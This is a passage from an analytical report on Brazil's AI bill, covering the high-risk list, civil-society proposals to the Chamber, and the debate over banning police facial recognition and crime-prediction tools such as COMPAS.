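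Regulators could return credit scoring to the high-risk list under Article 15, where a high potential for unlawful discriminatory bias is one of the criteria. They could also treat loans as an "essential" private service under Article 14, IV. The European Union's AI Act classifies credit scoring under essential services, but a Brazilian bank could object that the 2023 bill listed credit separately and that senators chose to leave it out.

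The narrower health clause could also exclude important systems. The American algorithm that chose patients for extra care neither diagnosed anyone nor guided a procedure, so a similar Brazilian system might not fall under the health clause, although the clause on access to essential services could still cover it.

The bill still classifies AI used in hiring, promotion, dismissal and performance evaluation as high-risk. It no longer lists the allocation of tasks, which was the clearest basis for covering an app that decides which courier gets which delivery. Senators Humberto Costa and Rogério Carvalho proposed that the guidelines on protecting workers guarantee human review of automated dismissals and disciplinary punishments. Gomes rejected this because he wanted the guidelines to offer minimum guarantees and leave the government to develop the policy. A dismissed worker can still invoke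 the general right to human review in Article 6, but that right depends on the context, the risk and the state of the technology. The guidelines also encourage training programmes, but these will not help someone who has already lost a job because of a faulty score.

Even uses that remain on the list may not be treated as high-risk. Article 16 lets sector regulators decide which applications within the listed areas count as high-risk, and Article 14 exempts systems that perform a narrow procedural task or do not influence the result. An employer may describe a program that ranks candidates as mere sorting, even though it clearly influences the result.

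### Cost and flexibility

Brazil's National Confederation of Industry, Google and Meta resisted the bill before the December 2024 vote, Brasil de Fato reported. Several amendments would have reduced companies' duties. Senado Federal describes one that would have deleted the preliminary assessment and another that would have made sector regulators study the effects of regulation before classifying AI as high-risk. Senator Marcos Rogério wanted to remove the guidelines on workers, which he considered excessive bureaucracy that could limit the use of AI.

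The Institute of Brazilian Lawyers (IAB) also wanted a more flexible law. Its *Parecer Inteligência Artificial* argues that AI develops too fast for traditional regulation and that rules based on technical standards soon become obsolete. It recommends regulating uses through general principles, with quick enforcement. The high-risk list partly meets this objection, because it names uses such as recruitment rather than particular technologies. But principles alone would bring back the weak enforcement that the coalition had criticised in PL 21-A/2020.

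Supporters of the list also cite its flexibility. The law professor Juliana Bonacorsi de Palma (2025), in *Nota técnica Sistema nacional de governança e regulação de IA*, defends a list of examples that regulators can revise as AI changes. Gomes also raised a concern about competition, since under a closed list companies in unlisted sectors could use equally risky systems without the same duties. A revisable list creates uncertainty, since a company may launch a product and later find it on the list. Article 16 reduces this uncertainty by requiring public participation, a study of the regulation's impact, a hearing for the affected businesses and a transition period.

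Coalizão Direitos na Rede gave its fullest reply to concerns about cost in *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA Classificação de Riscos*, its August 2025 briefing on risk. Duties grow with risk, so most of the burden falls on companies whose products can do the most harm. The law also exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. The coalition therefore concludes that a compulsory preliminary assessment would not affect innovation at all. That goes too far, because a company deciding whether to develop a product will consider what it must spend before selling it. The briefing doesn't estimate that cost.

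The coalition would let regulators simplify or waive the preliminary assessment for small companies and start-ups, but would hold these firms to the same duties as everyone else for high-risk products. It fears that otherwise small firms would develop the risky systems under lighter rules and large groups would then buy the firms.

### The requests to the Chamber in August 2025

In its briefing on risk, Coalizão Direitos na Rede asks deputies to make the preliminary assessment compulsory for every company and to restore credit scoring to the high-risk list. It also asks them to restore large-scale systems that recommend content to keep people online, which Gomes removed in December 2024, calling the clause too vague and citing freedom of expression. The coalition replies that such systems can discriminate and work poorly in some languages. It also wants to add systems that help courts with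 administrative tasks, because these too can affect access to justice. It does not ask deputies to restore systems that allocate work tasks.

In its companion briefing on rights, *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA Rol de Direitos*, Coalizão Direitos na Rede tries to make protection depend less on the list. People could demand an explanation or human review for a system in any category once they showed that it had caused harm or put them in danger. This would help the refused loan applicant even if credit stayed off the list, but she would need some evidence of harm before she could get the explanation.

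The coalition also proposes a smaller change to Article 5, §2, which requires clear language and transparency in systems *intended* for vulnerable groups. It wants the requirement to cover systems that *affect* these groups. Many credit models, for example, affect people who live in poor Black neighbourhoods, though few companies design the models for them.

Article 8 waives human supervision of a high-risk system where it is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and requires effective alternatives instead. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's strictest request is to keep such systems off the market. This is easy to defend when nobody can supervise a system that decides on benefits, but harder when supervision is possible though very expensive and another safeguard works equally well.

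The coalition did not try to fix the definition of indirect discrimination in either briefing. It copied the Senate's clause on "illicit or abusive" discrimination verbatim into its preferred version of Article 5 and proposed no amendment to Article 4. If deputies accepted every proposal in the two briefings, the lender in the hypothetical case would have to assess its model and explain its refusals, but the applicant would still have to show that using postcodes was abusive or illicit.

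## Facial recognition and predictive policing: the demand for a ban

The coalition asked Congress to ban police facial recognition and software that predicts who will commit crimes, whereas for decisions about loans and jobs it asked for assessments, explanations and human review. The Senate agreed to both bans in principle, but it exempted the main police use of live facial recognition, the search for people with arrest warrants, and left some kinds of crime prediction lawful.

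### How live face matching works

Remote biometric identification means identifying people from a distance by their bodies or faces. In the usual police version, a camera films a street or an entrance, and software finds each face in the picture. It turns each face into a template, a list of numbers representing the face's features, and compares it with the templates of people on a watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score. If a score passes a set threshold, the software alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop the person. A lower threshold finds more wanted people but produces more false alerts.

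Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Miniguia para juristas sobre o uso de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2022), a guide for lawyers, distinguishes facial recognition from photographic identification, in which a victim or witness picks a suspect from pictures. Brazilian police have also arrested innocent people because of photographic identification, but those cases are not evidence against facial recognition cameras.

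Even a system with a small error rate can produce mostly false alerts when it scans a crowd. Suppose, for illustration, that 50,000 people enter a stadium and ten of them are wanted by the police. If the system recognises nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others, it produces about 50 false alerts, some 85 percent of the total. If half the crowd is Black and the software wrongly flags Black people three times as often as white people, about 38 of the 50 people wrongly flagged will be Black. A stricter threshold might cut the error rate to one in 10,000, leaving five false alerts, but the system might then miss three of the wanted people instead of one.

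Azevedo and colleagues cite police trials of facial recognition in Wales. At the Champions League final in Cardiff in 2017, the system produced 2,470 alerts, of which 2,297 (93%) were false. That percentage is a share of the alerts, not of the people scanned. South Wales Police blamed poor watchlist photographs and said that false alerts had led to no arrests. In Brazil, cameras at a 2019 street carnival in Feira de Santana, Bahia, captured more than 1.3 million faces and produced 903 alerts, which led to 15 arrests, according to the research centre CESeC. Some of the alerts that led to no arrest may have been correct, since police can lose a person in a crowd.

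### Why the coalition rejects safeguards

Azevedo and colleagues base the demand for a ban partly on the higher error rates for Black people and the racist history of police watchlists. They add that because of a mistake, an innocent person may face investigation, arrest or even conviction, and an officer whose body camera gives a false warning may instantly decide to aim a gun.

The coalition also objects to facial recognition when it works correctly, because to find one person the system must scan everyone who passes, including people whom nobody suspects of anything. It fears that people who expect to be identified will stay away from demonstrations. In its May 2024 submission, the coalition adds that this effect doesn't depend on whether a person's face is on the watchlist (Coalizão Direitos na Rede, 2024).

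Supporters of safeguards propose trained operators, supervision and human responsibility for mistakes. Azevedo and colleagues reply that these would not make the technology compatible with the Constitution, because it can discriminate on a massive scale. They also appeal to the precautionary principle, under which the state should prevent serious harm without waiting for full proof. They dismiss safeguards too quickly, because an officer who compares the two photographs carefully before approaching anyone will prevent some wrongful stops. But this check does not affect the scanning or who is on the list, so the coalition's case for a ban is stronger on those points than on error.

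### Mistaken stops and the Brazilian figures

In April 2024, police led João Antônio Trindade Bastos away from his seat at a football final in Aracaju, the capital of Sergipe, because a facial recognition system had mistaken him for a wanted man. The state then suspended the system. Bastos is Black, as O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025) notes. The coalition told senators about this case and about a mother and son whom police stopped violently in Bahia, but its submission gives no names or date for the Bahia case.

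The 2025 briefing on risk in Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* links to press reports of other mistakes. One is about a woman whom police took away in a van in 2023. Another is about an elderly man in São Paulo whom the city's system mistook for a fugitive rapist. Brasil de Fato reports that police in Rio de Janeiro put a man named Natan in a patrol car and later showed him a photograph of somebody else. When he asked why they had come straight to him, they pointed to a camera across from the railway station. This suggests a false alert but doesn't prove one.

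These cases show that human review can fail, or can come only after the police have humiliated someone, but they do not show how often this happens. O Jacaré quotes a 2025 survey by CESeC and the federal public defender's office (DPU) as finding that more than half of the police stops prompted by facial recognition resulted in mistaken identifications. That is a share of stops, not of faces scanned, and it is alarming because an officer had already decided to act in each case.

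Rápido no Ar's *Reconhecimento facial está presente em todos os estados do Brasil* reports that O Panóptico, CESeC's monitoring project, identified 184 people arrested through facial recognition in 2019, more than 90 percent of them Black. CESeC's original analysis that year covered 151 arrests and calculated the percentage only from cases where it could establish the person's race. About half of those arrests took place in Bahia, where some 80 percent of the population is Black or mixed-race. The figure shows that Black people bear most of the consequences, but it includes arrests of people who really were wanted, so it cannot show whether the disparity came from the software, the warrants or the placement of the cameras. Pablo Nunes, CESeC's coordinator, says that those arrested were mainly young Black people accused of non-violent crimes.

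The project found 509 arrests between 2019 and 2022, and Pablo Nunes believes the true number is much higher. The technology has since spread. CESeC/DPU's *Mapeando a Vigilância Biométrica* (2025) counts 337 active projects, with 81 million people potentially under surveillance. At the Chamber's hearing of 30 September 2025 (*Sistemas de IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas*), Nunes put the totals at 442 projects and 87 million people. Some of the increase may come from better counting.

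Cost is another part of the coalition's case. A 2023 Panóptico study of Bahia calculated that the money spent on the state's project could have bought 1,500 ambulances, built 300 emergency clinics or run a major hospital for more than 32 years. The comparison does not show what Bahia got in return, which depends on how many of the people arrested the police would have found anyway and whether crime fell. Transparência Brasil's *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)* reports that public bodies often cannot say whether their systems work. It also reports that in Goiás newly opened companies with no evident expertise won contracts worth millions, usually without competitive bidding.

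### If the software became fairer

The accuracy gap between ethnic groups can shrink. In 2023, Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the live system used by the police in London and South Wales. With a watchlist of 10,000 people and a strict threshold, the system wrongly flagged about one person in 6,000, and the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups. At lower thresholds, it wrongly flagged Black people more often than others. Nunes told deputies that studies from 2025 still found bias despite technical progress, and British test results published in December 2025 support him. A different program, used to search police photographs, produced false matches at one setting for 0.04 percent of white people, 5.5 percent of Black people and 9.9 percent of Black women.

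A legislator who objects only to unequal error should therefore require independent tests and a minimum threshold, and ban the products that fail. The coalition's other arguments don't depend on unequal error. Police could still place most cameras in Black neighbourhoods, where an equal error rate per face would produce more false alerts because the cameras scanned more faces. Even with perfect matching, they could fill the watchlist with people wanted for minor drug offences rather than for violence. But a ban on cameras would leave the unjust warrants in force, and officers could still carry them out by other means, so the argument about watchlists supports reforming the warrants at least as strongly as it supports a ban.

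The strongest argument for a total ban is that facial recognition scans everyone, which better accuracy would not change. This argument is also the least specific to racism, since the cameras scan white passers-by too. The coalition links it to racism by arguing that constant surveillance most burdens people whom the police already treat as suspects.

The police have a serious argument for facial recognition. When they look for a fugitive, a judge has already ordered the arrest, and no officer can memorise thousands of faces. *Reconhecimento Facial* (2026), co-written by members of Rio's military police, examines how effective the technology is in arresting fugitives and presents such tools as a way to contain crime. São Paulo's city government displays a running count of arrests made with its camera network on a public "prisômetro", or arrest meter, but the meter does not show how many innocent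 people the police stopped. Authorities also used facial recognition to identify people who stormed government buildings in Brasília in January 2023, according to Biometric Update's *As Brazil debates AI bill, calls for facial recognition bans emerge*.

The search for missing people is harder for the coalition to oppose. There is no arrest warrant for a lost child, and her family would probably accept the scanning of a bus station for a few hours. The coalition replies that facial recognition scans everyone present, whatever its permitted purpose. That is true, but a search for one child, with a time limit and immediate deletion of all other faces, intrudes far less than a permanent search for every fugitive in the country. The coalition has a stronger argument against the infrastructure, because a city that installs cameras to find missing children can later use them to search for other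 people.

Some deputies prefer to regulate the technology in a separate bill, PL 1828/2023, by Deputy Rodrigo Gambale. The version before the Chamber in July 2026 would allow facial recognition in stations, trains, streets and public buildings but forbid mass surveillance, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara pode votar projeto que regulamenta uso de câmeras de reconhecimento facial* (2026). A search for a missing person would need a formal request from a relative or an authority, a time limit and auditable records. The bill has since moved to the Senate, which registered it on 1 September 2026, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 1828, de 2023* (2023). In the coalition's view, these two provisions, the permission and the ban on mass surveillance, contradict each other, because cameras that compare every face in a street already amount to mass surveillance.

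### The prohibited uses in three texts

The list of excessive-risk uses grew as the AI bill passed through the Senate.

| Use | 2023 bill | April 2024 draft | Senate text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | Prohibited if subliminal | Prohibited if subliminal | Prohibited if that is the purpose |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities to cause harm | Prohibited | Prohibited; adds socio-economic situation | Prohibited for any vulnerability, if that is the purpose |
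| Universal social scoring by the state | Prohibited if illegitimate or disproportionate | Same | Same |
| Material showing child sexual abuse | Not listed | Prohibited | Prohibited if that is the purpose |
| Autonomous weapons | Not listed | Prohibited without meaningful human control, or if unlawful or unpredictable | Prohibited |
| Scoring people's risk of offending | High risk | Prohibited | Prohibited if that is the purpose |
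| Live remote biometric identification | Allowed for public security under conditions | Prohibited, with four exceptions | Prohibited, with four exceptions |

The coalition won a clear change on weapons. In May 2024 it asked Gomes to remove the conditions under which the draft would have allowed autonomous weapons, and the Senate text contains no such conditions. It also asked him to prohibit developing and distributing excessive-risk systems, as well as using them, and the Senate added a ban on development.

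#### Live identification

The 2023 bill allowed continuous remote identification for public security only if a specific federal law provided for it and a court authorised it in connection with an individual prosecution. It also limited its use to three purposes: prosecuting crimes with a maximum sentence of more than two years, searching for victims or missing people, and dealing with crimes in progress. The police could not have relied on this article until Congress passed the additional law.

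Azevedo and colleagues wanted to delete the article and prohibit biometric identification for public security, whether in live or recorded images. They also thought the article's court-order requirement for crimes in progress was unconstitutional, because the Constitution lets police arrest someone caught in the act without a court order. This objection partly confuses permission to arrest with permission to use the cameras. Later drafts removed the difficulty by dropping the requirement, which was the opposite of what the coalition wanted.

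The April 2024 draft looked stricter because it began with a prohibition. In fact, it no longer required a federal law, and it demanded prior court authorisation only for criminal investigations and proceedings. It also added the recapture of fugitives and the execution of warrants. The coalition asked Gomes to strike out every exception, but he kept all four with small changes. Article 13, IV, of the Senate text, which Coalizão Direitos na Rede reproduces, prohibits remote biometric identification "in real time and in spaces accessible to the public", except for:

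- (a) "criminal inquiry or proceedings", with prior, reasoned court authorisation, if there are reasonable signs that someone took part in an offence, no other means of proof exists and the offence is not a minor one;
- (b) the "search for victims of crimes and missing persons", or a serious and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety;
- (c) crimes in progress punishable by more than two years' imprisonment, "with immediate communication to the judicial authority";
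- (d) the "recapture of escaped defendants" and the execution of arrest warrants and restrictive measures ordered by a court.

Exception (d) weakens the ban the most. Police cannot use cameras to find people with warrants without scanning everyone else, and the exception sets no limit on the place, the duration or the seriousness of the offence. It requires a judge to have ordered the arrest, but not to have approved the use of cameras. A search for wanted people like the one that led police to Bastos would therefore remain lawful.

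The Senate also weakened human review. Under the 2023 bill, the responsible official had to review a match "before taking any action" against the person. Article 13, § 2, still requires a review, along with proportionality and protection against discrimination, but it no longer specifies when. An officer could argue that checking someone's documents during a stop is enough. Restoring the old phrase would directly address the harm in the Sergipe case, even if deputies refused a ban.

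The European Union's AI Act also has exceptions but is stricter. Police there need a national law and authorisation from a judge or independent authority, though in urgent cases they can start first and request authorisation within 24 hours. They can search for suspects only in connection with listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

In August 2025, Coalizão Direitos na Rede again asked for a ban without exceptions. It complained that the exempted uses were in a "normative limbo" because the bill does not assign them a risk level or specify which governance rules apply. The objection is strong because police could end up with fewer duties than an employer who uses recruitment software.

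Yet the coalition's proposed wording is narrower than its earlier demand. It covers only live identification, so police could still search recorded video for a face. It also limits the ban to identification "for purposes of public security", whereas the Senate's prohibition applies to anyone. If deputies adopted it, a shopping centre that scanned customers for commercial reasons would fall outside the ban, although data protection law would still apply.

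Coalition members have not always insisted on a total ban in public. Before the Senate vote, André Fernandes, a coalition member and a director of IP.rec, told Brasil de Fato that facial recognition should be restricted to cases with court authorisation and a legal basis. This position is close to exception (a) and could be a fallback if the Chamber keeps some police use.

#### Predicting who will commit a crime

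The 2023 bill classified tools that assess a person's risk of offending as high-risk. Azevedo and colleagues objected that this classification would legitimise the tools. They argued that a defendant should be punished for what he has done and not for what he is, and that such tools automate racist practices and worsen the mass imprisonment of Black people.

Their main example was COMPAS, an American program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016, ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 44.9 percent of Black defendants and 23.5 percent of white defendants as higher-risk. Among those who reoffended, it had labelled 28 percent of Black defendants and 47.7 percent of white defendants as lower-risk.

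The developer, Northpointe, replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score implied about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Among defendants labelled higher-risk, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended. Both sides' figures were correct. Researchers later proved that when two groups have different recorded rates of reoffending, an imperfect score cannot meet both standards at once, except in special cases.

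Azevedo and colleagues write that COMPAS rated Black people as more likely to reoffend although statistics showed the opposite. That is wrong, because the recorded reoffending rate in Broward County was higher for Black defendants. The better argument is that the people wrongly rated as likely to reoffend were mainly Black, and that the records partly reflect whom the police choose to arrest. Fernandes also cites the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced to six years in prison after considering his COMPAS score. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence in 2016 but required warnings about the limits of such scores.

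The April 2024 draft moved these tools to the prohibited list, and the Senate kept them there. Article 13, I, (c), forbids systems whose purpose is to assess the personality, characteristics or past behaviour of individuals or groups in order to estimate their risk of offending or reoffending. A Brazilian equivalent of COMPAS would clearly fall under it. The clause is broader in one respect than the European rule, which prohibits such predictions only when they are based solely on profiling or personality traits.

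But the clause covers assessments of individuals or groups. A program that predicts which streets will have the most burglaries and sends patrols there does not necessarily make such an assessment, so the ban probably does not apply to it, even though these programs are the clearest case of feedback between patrols and crime records.

The high-risk list in Article 14 allows police to search large sets of data for patterns and "behavioural profiles" (item IX). Item X covers investigations by administrative authorities and includes predicting an offence from profiles of individuals, which Article 13 appears to prohibit. A court could give priority to the ban, or it could treat item X as a special rule for bodies such as tax inspectorates. Congress could avoid the dispute by deleting the words about prediction from item X.

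Coalizão Direitos na Rede wants to move item X to the prohibited list. It also wants to remove "with the purpose of" from Article 13, because intent is hard to prove. The change would matter if a company sold a general data-analysis program that could also score people's risk of offending, then denied building it for that purpose. In 2023 the coalition wanted to ban item IX as well, but it now asks only for safeguards, including the use of anonymous data where possible and respect for non-discrimination.

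The coalition also wants to ban emotion recognition in public and semi-open spaces, except for supervised clinical treatment with consent. The Senate text treats it as high-risk. The coalition argues that facial features do not reliably reveal emotions and compares the technology to the work of Cesare Lombroso, the nineteenth-century criminologist who claimed to recognise born criminals by their bodies.
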